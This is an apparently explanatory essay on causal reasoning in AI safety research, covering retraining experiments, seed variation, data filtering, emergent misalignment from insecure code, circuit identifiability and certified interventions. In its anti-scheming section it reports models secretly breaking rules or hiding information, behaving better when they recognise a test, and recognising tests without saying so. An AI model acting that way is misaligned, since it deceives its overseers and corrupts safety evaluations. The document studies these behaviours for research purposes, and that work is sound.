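A training ingredient can't be switched off after training, so researchers who want to learn directly what it did have to train the model again without it.

Removing a part from a finished model tests what the model now depends on, while retraining without an ingredient tests what difference that ingredient made. Suppose a developer trains a customer-service assistant on examples of declining to give out addresses, and researchers then find a direction whose removal stops the assistant from declining. The finished model depends on that direction, but the examples may have made no difference, because an assistant that never saw them might have learned to decline from other data. Or the examples may have changed how the model responded to later stages of training, which removing one part afterwards would not undo. An ingredient can therefore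 be necessary during training even if removing a part of the finished model has no effect.

### One training run is a sample of one

Two training runs on the same data produce different models because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes fine-tuning models five times on the same data, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is not about safety, reports that the variation between identical runs was roughly twice the error that researchers usually quote.

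The estimand is the average difference between models trained with the ingredient and models trained without it, over all the runs that might have happened. The unit of the study is therefore the training run, and a thousand prompts given to one model are a thousand measurements of a single unit. With R runs per condition and n prompts per run, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is

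√[2(σ² + s²/n) / R],

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and s is the standard deviation between prompts. Suppose σ is 3 percentage points and the models answer about 20% of prompts harmfully. With one run per condition and 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 4.6 points, but an analyst who ignored the variation between runs would report 1.8. Using 100,000 prompts would lower the true figure only to 4.2 points, whereas five runs with 1,000 prompts each would lower it to 2.1.

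A study with one run per condition can't estimate σ, the variation between runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that separating the effect of a data recipe from that of one particular pretraining run requires two runs of the same recipe. One run per condition is enough to show which of two particular models is safer, and it is also good evidence about the ingredient if the effect is far larger than any plausible variation between runs.

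### Pretraining without a dangerous subject

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering pretraining data can keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict general text. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents connected with biological threats. They identified these documents using a list of keywords and, in one version, a classifier that re-examined some of the flagged documents.

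The keyword filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Training the filtered models on less text might have reduced their general knowledge, so the researchers trained them twice on some of the remaining text to bring every model to 550 billion tokens. In the version with the classifier, they also filled gaps in the final phase with documents that had passed the classifier, which kept the amount of scientific text similar. The experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing threat-related text with other text, rather than the effect of only removing it.

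The researchers measured knowledge with a multiple-choice test of biology related to misuse. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so a model could beat chance without knowing the subject. They dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. These models showed no apparent loss on general tests, so it is unlikely that they were simply worse overall.

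O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which suppresses the same knowledge in a model that has already learned it. At first, circuit breaking and filtering scored about equally well. After further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the suppression quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. They also resisted training on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject. Two models can therefore appear to lack the same knowledge while differing in ways that only their training history explains. The filtered models could still use information on the subject when it appeared in the prompt.

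The error bars in *Deep Ignorance* show variation across repeated attacks on the same models, not across repeated pretraining runs. Still, chance variation between pretraining runs is unlikely to explain the main result, because a model has little opportunity to learn specialised facts from text that doesn't contain them.

### Pretraining on examples of good behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies, such as willingness to help with harm. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied such tendencies in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained 6.9-billion-weight models on different amounts of text about AI, then gave them 4,174 questions that each offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

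| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last two rows make the best comparison. Both models were trained on a similar amount of extra text about AI, around 1% of their training data, and the main difference was what the AI systems in that text chose to do. The researchers had generated thousands of documents about scenarios similar to the questions in the first column, so a low score there might reflect practice. They generated none for the second column, where the gap was still 34 points.

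A loss of ability can't explain the fall to 9%, because a model that guesses would choose the misaligned action half the time. But the unfiltered model's 45% is close to that rate, so part of the improvement may come from learning to recognise which option counts as aligned. Choosing an option on a test is also easier than behaving well during a long task.

Each condition had only one run, because each run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip. The error bars show variation across eight question formats. The unfiltered model also started from the baseline run in *Deep Ignorance*, so if that run was unusual, it would distort both studies. The 36-point drop from adding aligned documents is much larger than the variation between seeds in the fine-tuning experiments above. The 6-point rise from adding misaligned documents could easily be due to chance, especially since it disappeared in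 the second column.

All four models were then trained as assistants in the same way. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training. If so, an ingredient's effect depends on the training that follows, which is another reason why analysing the internals of the finished model can't measure it.

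### Insecure code and the reason for writing it

Removing an ingredient can remove several things at once. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They used two comparison datasets to find out what had caused it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe and retest both datasets in *Conditional misalignment*.

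| Training set | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | Ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | No |

The secure version suggests that training on code alone does not cause the problem. Insecure code was not sufficient either, because the educational version has exactly the same answers as the insecure one but did not cause the problem. Betley and colleagues proposed that the context matters because a legitimate request explains the insecure code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

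In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) extend the secure-code comparison to other kinds of training data. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with harmless answers.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the educational result depends on how the test questions are framed. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with seven seeds per dataset. The educational models almost never gave misaligned answers to standard questions. When the questions had an educational framing like the one in training, 7.1% of their answers were misaligned, while the rate for models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The legitimate purpose apparently confined the misalignment to contexts similar to training, at least in GPT-4.1. In GPT-4o, the rate with the educational framing was only 0.3%.

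They also tested sample conversations with a helpful and harmless assistant as a safety ingredient. They trained models on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of these conversations, with three seeds for each amount. After 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment on standard questions was close to zero. When a prompt asked for answers laid out like code, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. Mixing the conversations with the insecure code worked less well. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, models still showed little misalignment on standard questions, but asking for the code layout produced misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in GPT-4o and 31.2% in GPT-4.1. An evaluator using only the standard questions would have greatly overestimated the safety ingredient's effect.

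Repeated runs mattered in these studies. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on data that gives a model a hidden Hitler persona, adding an instruction meant to suppress it. On one harmless-looking test prompt, some of these models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did in up to 90% of answers. The researchers excluded the one run in which the instruction failed to suppress the persona under normal conditions. Excluding it makes sense for studying models in which the instruction worked, but an estimate of how often the instruction works has to include all ten runs.

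Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code with two seeds each, and scored 720 answers from every trained model. Two models showed emergent misalignment with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. A researcher who trained Llama-3.1-70B with only one seed could have concluded either that it showed emergent misalignment or that it didn't, because the gap between the insecure and secure versions was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed (not statistically significant) and 2.06 points with the other (highly significant).

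Domingues and colleagues used one seed per condition but gave each harmful dataset and its comparison set the same seed. They argue that training randomness therefore can't explain the differences. Sharing a seed removes some of the variation, but the two runs still diverge once the answers in the data differ, so another seed might produce a different gap.

### When a weaker model looks safer

Retraining, like ablation, can reduce harmful answers simply by damaging the model. For example, a model might give harmful answers to 40 of 100 requests before retraining. Afterwards it might give 50 incoherent answers, 20 harmful ones and 30 safe ones. The harmful share of all answers has halved to 20%, but among coherent answers it is still 40%.

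Domingues and colleagues therefore score coherence separately and count only coherent answers. Their benchmark also treats refusals differently depending on the behaviour being tested. Refusing a dangerous request counts as a safe answer, but the hallucination test leaves refusals out because a model could otherwise look more truthful by declining to answer. Loss of ability can also look like misalignment, for instance when a damaged model gives bad medical advice because it no longer knows the right answer.

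A small drop in an average score can hide a larger drop on one test. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the average score on seven ability tests fell from 0.49 to 0.45 when documents about aligned AI were added throughout pretraining. The score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 0.66 to 0.55. Guessing would earn 0.50 on that test, so the model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. With only one run per condition, it is unclear how much of these drops the documents caused.

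### Comparing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at some point in its training. Comparing successive checkpoints takes much less compute than retraining, but the later checkpoint has had more training in total as well as an additional stage. Developers usually apply the stages in a single order, so the comparison shows at most what a stage adds to the ones before it.

Heidari and colleagues compared OLMo 3 before and after a training stage that teaches the model to prefer better answers to worse ones. The share of responses that showed any sign of evaluation awareness fell from 3.7% to 2.5% in the smaller model but rose from 3.4% to 3.8% in the larger one. They also cite an experiment in which extending only the final reinforcement-learning stage roughly doubled these signs. Extending one stage is more informative than comparing different stages because the earlier training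 stays the same. To separate the effect of the kind of training from the effect of the amount, researchers would need to give a second copy of the model the same amount of a different kind of training.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints from both the insecure-code and secure-code runs, so they could compare the two models during training. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, when its alignment was still close to that of the model trained on secure code. The alignment gap opened later. Both models had taken the same number of steps, so the amount of training alone can't explain the gap. The researchers counted a checkpoint as safe if the gap was not statistically significant, which is weaker than showing that there was no gap.

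The timing of an ingredient is also easy to confuse with its quantity. Tice and colleagues found that the finished assistant made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time when they added aligned documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, compared with 13.2% when they spread about ten times as many documents throughout pretraining. Late documents seem more efficient, but the experiment changed both the timing and the amount.

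*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It compares models trained on safety reflections (passages about whether a text is safe) only in later training with models trained on them in pretraining as well. Using reflections in both stages raised the share of unsafe responses that the model caught from 80.4% to 91.2%, but the share of its warnings that were correct fell from 97.8% to 94.9%. Per 1,000 unsafe responses, the model would catch about 110 more and wrongly flag about 30 more harmless ones. Part of the gain could therefore come from a greater tendency to label responses unsafe. The models trained on reflections in both stages also saw more reflections in total.

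### The anti-scheming study

In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a comparison of models before and after training designed to stop scheming. They measured covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks a rule or hides relevant information. Covert actions fell sharply after the training, but mentions of being tested became more common in the models' reasoning. A model that believes it is being tested has a reason to behave well, so the training could have made the models more honest, better at noticing tests, or both.

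Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed remarks about being evaluated in the models' written reasoning, and measured how the rate of covert actions changed. Just comparing runs with and without such remarks could mislead, because scenarios that look like tests may also offer less temptation. Editing the reasoning keeps the model and the scenario the same. According to Heidari and colleagues, reasoning about being evaluated lowered the rate of covert actions, so some of the measured improvement may come from awareness of the test.

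It is harder to tell how much. Suppose a study produced the figures below, and edits confirmed that the remarks themselves cause the difference between the middle two columns.

| | Runs that mention a test | Covert actions when it is mentioned | Covert actions otherwise | Covert actions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 15% | 12.2% |
| After training | 60% | 1% | 2% | 1.4% |

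If only the number of remarks had changed, covert actions would have fallen to 60% × 1% + 40% × 15% = 6.6%, so the remarks would account for 5.6 of the 10.8 points. If the behaviour had changed first, the rate would have fallen to 20% × 1% + 80% × 2% = 1.8%, leaving 0.4 points for the remarks. Their share is 52% or 4% depending on which change is counted first, because the two changes interact as a pair of safeguards does.

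Unspoken awareness could mislead even more, because the same table could arise if the training only helped the model notice tests. Suppose that after training the model mentions the test in 60% of runs, recognises it silently in 37% and misses it in 3%. It still acts covertly in 1% of runs where it recognises the test and 15% where it doesn't. The rate in runs without a remark is then (37 × 1% + 3 × 15%) / 40, or about 2%, as in the table. Deleting the remarks would not remove the silent awareness.

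A model could realistically recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Being asked may itself prompt the suspicion, so the answers given afterwards don't show what the models had recognised while they were working.

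Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a better measure by training a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. None of the probes and other tools they used to read activations could reliably predict whether the sign would appear. The sign is also an imperfect measure. When the developer's instructions identified the model as one that uses the sign, it appeared in 99.7% of answers to an exam-style benchmark but only 5% of answers to a benchmark of harmful requests.

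Inserting a remark about a test may change the model's beliefs, but it can also remind the model of the rules. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a similar problem with prompts. Telling models that a prompt was "designed to test your behavior" increased remarks about testing and greatly reduced bias in almost all of them. The models may have believed they were being tested, or they may have taken the note as a request to be careful. Comparing the results with those from an edit that mentions the rules but not a test would help separate these explanations. The effect of remarks may also differ between models, since similar edits hardly changed the answers of the eight open models described earlier. Steering can affect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested, but it may also affect refusal directly.

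Schoen and colleagues found that models' awareness of being tested increased greatly after reinforcement learning aimed at capability, without any anti-scheming training. A later checkpoint could therefore show fewer covert actions without any attempt to make it safer. Donnelly and colleagues cite another retraining experiment, in which models that had learned how evaluations are designed scored as safer without mentioning that they were being tested.

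A stronger version of the anti-scheming study would start from one checkpoint and continue training several copies with the anti-scheming examples and several with an equal amount of unrelated material. If awareness of being tested rose equally in both groups, the anti-scheming examples would not have caused the increase. Inserting and removing remarks about being tested in both groups would then show whether the training reduces covert actions when the model does not mention a test. This design would still need a reliable measure of unspoken awareness, or scenarios that the models can't distinguish from ordinary use.

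## What interventions leave undetermined: identification, selection and transport

Retraining a model, ablating part of it, steering it and switching off a filter are all interventions, so they give stronger evidence about causes than observation does. But each one measures the effect of a particular change on a particular set of inputs, and researchers often draw wider conclusions from the result.

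### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the problem with refusal, taking the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy in turn.

| Level | Finding | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at one layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Setting those activations to a chosen value changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
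| Counterfactual | On one prompt that jailbroke the model, a certain change would have led to a refusal | The change would have worked in this run | The change would work on other prompts |

A quantity is identifiable if every explanation that fits the evidence gives it the same value. A probe's accuracy does not identify how changing a layer would affect refusals, because an earlier layer could influence both the layer's activations and the refusals. Changing the layer identifies that effect but not the mechanism behind it, since changing a different part of the model might have the same effect.

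### Rerunning a single prompt

A developer investigating an incident may want to know whether a component was necessary for one particular refusal. Joshi and colleagues write this claim as

y(x₀ with h_S set to 0) ≠ y(x₀),

where x₀ is the prompt, y is the output and h_S is the activations of a set of parts S. They argue that it is a counterfactual claim and needs a structural model, which specifies how each variable depends on the others and what stays fixed when one of them changes.

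One reply is that the developer has every weight of the network and can run it again. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) treats the network itself as the structural model and points out that a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine the output. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about a toy network, tests counterfactuals this way by transplanting parts of one run into another.

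This reply is correct for a precisely specified change. If the developer specifies the neurons, sets them to zero and lets every later layer respond, the second run shows exactly what the network would have produced. But the developer has to choose the replacement value and whether to let later layers respond, and the ablation studies found that both choices can change the answer.

Randomness also complicates the comparison, because reusing the same random draws can give an answer that depends on an arbitrary detail of the software. Suppose the intact model declines a request with probability 60% and answers it with probability 40%. The edited model declines with probability 30%, answers with probability 40% and asks a question with probability 30%. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the options in proportion to their probabilities. If the draw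 is 0.5, the intact model declines. The edited model answers if the program lists the options in the order decline, answer, ask, but it asks a question if the order is decline, ask, answer. Both orders produce the right probabilities but give different results for this run.

A more serious difficulty is that people usually ask about concepts rather than neurons, for example whether the model would have complied if it had not recognised the request as harmful. The network's code has no variable called "recognised harm", so researchers have to choose activations to represent it, and the rerun only tests what happens when those activations change. Joshi and colleagues are right that answering this question also requires a model that links activations to concepts. They list determining when activation patching gives the correct counterfactual answer as an open problem.

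### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards of interpretability research lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and called it perfect if it always gave the right answer.

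A search found 85 perfect circuits and an average of 536 ways to interpret the neurons in each one as logic gates, such as AND and OR, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues also tried the reverse approach, which starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first". They tested two algorithms, looking for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with 159 different mappings in total.

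In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the approach that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had only one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that networks with more to do may have fewer ways to do it. Some of the circuits may also differ only by a connection that has little effect. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models might not have the same problem, but argue that someone would have to show why.

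Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a related problem in language models. Goodfire had demonstrated that removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. This prompted Yavuz to ask how many neurons such a change requires and whether different ones could produce it.

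Yavuz tested three small models on questions with an intermediate step, such as a Lion King question whose answer is Scar but which requires identifying Simba first. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the intermediate question. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer to the final one. Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the Lion King question, four neurons were enough to change the preference in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preference.

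These separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident, appearing in 13 of 15 low-confidence cases and 4 of 13 high-confidence cases. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high confidence after seeing some of the results. The study also identified the subsets from the scores of the two answers, without checking what the model wrote.

Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that can each produce a behaviour alone. If refusal works like this, a model may keep refusing after it loses one circuit. Yavuz, by contrast, found separate groups of neurons that can each change the answer, so if refusal works that way, a developer who protects one group during later training may still lose the refusals through changes to another.

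Additional tests can rule out some candidate circuits. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* compares circuits in a toy network by replacing the circuit and by replacing everything around it. Several circuits scored perfectly on sufficiency and necessity. When the post also tested whether the rest of the network could produce or disrupt the behaviour, only one set of neurons scored highest, but circuits that connected those neurons differently still had identical scores.

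*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that circuits in larger models are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. The choice between candidate circuits can also matter in practice, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

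### Matching a network to an algorithm

Some researchers claim to know which algorithm a model follows, for example that it first judges whether a request is harmful and then decides whether to refuse. They often test such claims with causal abstraction, which checks whether the network and the algorithm respond to interventions in the same way:

1. The researchers write an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as "harmful: yes or no".
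2. They train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable.
3. They run the network on two inputs, copy those coordinates from the second run into the first, and convert the result back into activations.
4. They check whether the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce if its variable had been swapped in the same way.

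The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. Most researchers use only linear alignment maps, which in practice rotate or reflect the activations. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed what happens without the restriction. They proved that a perfect alignment map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network, provided that five conditions hold:

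- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof works because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Since no two inputs produce the same activations, the map can assign each combination of inputs to activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. A perfect score may therefore come from the map and be no evidence of how the network works.

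The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map by training, or that the map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested both using the task with Mary and John, on language models of 31 million to 410 million weights. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, a complex map was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. On another task, with an algorithm that copies part of the input, the accuracy of complex maps stayed around 50%, probably because they were still not complex enough.

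One response is to keep using linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although smaller networks do. However, *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. A slightly more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

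Researchers can detect some of these errors by repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits the untrained copy equally well, its fit to the trained network is not evidence that the trained network follows that algorithm. In the experiments with Mary and John, the complex maps would fail this check.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm genuinely agree under all corresponding interventions, this does not show where the network represents each variable. A developer who wants to monitor or protect the part that judges harmfulness also needs to know where that part is.

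### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu argue that researchers often report a good test result as if it proved a causal claim. For example, researchers may show that a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour and conclude that the model uses that circuit, without saying why no other circuit could be responsible. Lin and Liu audited 30 papers and found none with a dedicated section on identification assumptions. They counted 19 papers that treated a test result as proof of a causal claim under a strict rule, and 26 under a looser one.

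These counts are uncertain because the two coders often disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of papers on which the coders agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. On whether a paper made the substitution, they agreed in 77% of cases, but chance alone would have produced agreement in about 60%, so κ was 0.43. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, κ was only 0.26.

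Lin and Liu take the low agreement on disclosure as further evidence that papers state their assumptions unclearly. The low agreement could also result from unclear coding rules, or from too little information in the titles and abstracts the coders read. In the smaller audit, one person coded ten papers and found that five made the substitution fully, three made it partly, and two avoided it. Both papers that avoided it were written to expose weaknesses in existing methods.

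Lin and Liu propose that authors should:

1. say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim or reporting an association
2. name the strategy that identifies the causal effect
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each
4. test each core assumption, show how sensitive the results are to it, or say what finding would count against it
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed

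Researchers who credit a circuit with a model's refusals might assume that no other part of the model can produce them. They could test this by removing the circuit and checking whether the model still refuses any requests. They could also commit in advance to calling it "a refusal circuit" rather than "the refusal circuit" if it does.

Lin and Liu recognise that such sections could become boilerplate. They suggest that reviewers check whether the stated assumptions and tests have any substance. Papers that make no causal claim would be exempt.

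### When practical success is enough

Other researchers think that interpretability needs practical results more than proofs of identification. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) propose judging methods by how well they do on test tasks chosen because success on them would bring researchers closer to an important goal. Méloux and colleagues also accept that several incompatible explanations may be harmless if people only need to predict or control a model's behaviour.

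Counts of missed attacks and false alarms are more useful for evaluating Google DeepMind's misuse probes than any theory of Gemini's internal mechanism would be.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if the method also works beyond that task. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which failed when the inputs changed. This warning is fair, but a pragmatist could respond by testing the probes on the new inputs. A mechanism identified on one set of prompts may not work on others either.

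The disagreement matters most when no direct test is possible, as with attacks nobody has invented yet. A developer who knows why a safeguard works can at least predict which changes would break it. For example, a filter that recognises particular phrases will probably fail against paraphrases, while one that recognises the meaning of a request may not. A reliable measurement of a filter's effect is usually enough to decide whether to keep it in its present use.

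### Choosing the largest of many effects

A language model has thousands of attention heads and often millions of neurons, so researchers looking for a safety component may test many candidates and report the most striking result. Suppose they use a 5% significance level to test 1,000 components that have no effect on safety. About 50 will appear to matter by chance. If they also test 20 components that do matter and detect 16 of them, about 50 of the roughly 66 apparent discoveries will be false.

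Selection also exaggerates effects. Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point. Among 1,000 components with no effect, the largest estimated reduction in harm will average about 3.2 points. The largest estimate is also too high on average when components have real effects, because a component is more likely to rank first if chance has inflated its estimate.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 components, each test uses a level of 0.005%, which keeps the chance of any false discovery at or below 5%. An estimated effect must then be about four standard errors from zero to count, instead of two, so researchers will miss more real effects.

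Alternatively, the researchers can test the best candidates again on new prompts. They might take the components with the ten largest effects from the first stage and test each at the 0.5% level. Because the new prompts were not used to choose these components, the selection does not inflate the new estimates. This fails if the researchers use the new results to choose different candidates and then test those on the same prompts.

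Confirming a result removes errors due to luck but can't correct a mistaken interpretation. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. On ten new questions, zeroing a group chosen using the original questions reduced it by 24%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also changed almost nothing, because those values hardly varied from one question to the next. The model depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried anything specific to the question, so the effect of zeroing them doesn't show that they carry information about capitals.

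The result of the search can also be unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can lead to a substantially different circuit. Researchers should therefore repeat the whole search with other examples, as well as confirm the circuit they found.

### What a certified result covers

Researchers often look at results as they arrive and stop once the evidence seems strong enough. As with testing many components, every look is another chance for a false finding. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, gives confidence intervals that remain valid however often researchers look and whenever they stop.

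The method starts with an estimand:

θ = E[Y(X, I)],

where X is an input drawn from a stated distribution, I is an intervention drawn from another stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. The score might be the share of a behaviour that returns when researchers restore a circuit.

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one sample size chosen in advance. Asiaee uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain θ. In the simplest version, the interval after n tests extends on either side of the average score by

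√[ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)], with δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

Here δ is the total allowed chance of error (0.05 for a 95% guarantee), and the values of δₙ over all sample sizes add up to δ. After 2,000 tests, the margin is 0.070. A comparable interval for a sample size fixed in advance would have a margin of 0.030, so being able to stop at any time more than doubles the margin.

In a more efficient version, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against a proposed value of θ. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The method rules out every value for which the gambler would have reached 20 dollars. When the scores vary little, this quickly excludes most values. In Asiaee's tests of circuits in GPT-2 small, the margin after 2,000 tests was about 0.005.

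Those circuits had between 3 and 13 attention heads and were meant to explain how the model completes the sentences about Mary and John. Restoring the largest circuit recovered an estimated 97.2% of the normal behaviour, and 102 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90%, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method. But all five circuits eventually passed a threshold of 95%, including the one with only three heads. The certificates show that each circuit recovers most of the behaviour, but not which of them, if any, is the mechanism. Asiaee says the method deals with estimation and leaves identification unsolved.

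A certificate also depends on the chosen interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee compressed an image classifier by keeping half of the units in one layer, and compared the two versions while swapping some of those units' values between images. The versions agreed in 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and in 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are valid, but they estimate different quantities.

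The basic guarantee covers one quantity chosen in advance. For researchers who select the best of many components, Asiaee suggests the Bonferroni correction, among other options. With 1,000 components and 2,000 tests of each, the correction would increase the margin in the simple version only from 0.070 to 0.081.

The method also lets researchers test likely failures more often without overestimating how common failures are. Suppose a type of intervention makes up 10% of the stated distribution, but researchers use it in 40% of their tests because it often exposes problems. They weight each of those tests by 10/40, or 0.25, and each of the others by 90/60, or 1.5. The weighted average again estimates θ for the stated distribution.

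### Applying a test result to ordinary use

Transport means applying an effect measured in one setting to another. It can fail even when the two settings are similar. The neuron groups that Yavuz selected for one question also worked on rephrasings of it, but had much weaker effects on other questions with the same two-step structure.

A filter outside the model raises the same issue. Suppose a developer tests one on simple requests and on agent tasks.

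| | Harmful outputs without filter | Harmful outputs with filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Agent tasks | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Test: 90% simple, 10% agent | 31% | 12.8% | 18.2 points |
| Deployment: 30% simple, 70% agent | 37% | 29.6% | 7.4 points |

The filter works exactly as well on each type of task in deployment as it did in the test, but its overall effect is less than half as large. To predict that effect, the developer can use standardisation again, this time weighting the result for each type by its share in deployment:

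effect in deployment = Σ P*(l) × [H₀(l) − H₁(l)],

where P*(l) is the share of type l in deployment, and H₀(l) and H₁(l) are the rates of harmful outputs in the test without and with the filter. For this example, 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 7.4 points.

The prediction may be much less precise than the original result. Suppose the developer used 1,000 prompts with the filter and a separate 1,000 without it, and only 100 in each group were agent tasks. The standard error is about 1.8 points for the test effect of 18.2, but about 4.9 points for the predicted effect of 7.4, because the prediction depends mainly on the small number of agent tasks. A developer who expects mostly agent tasks in deployment should include more of them in the test.

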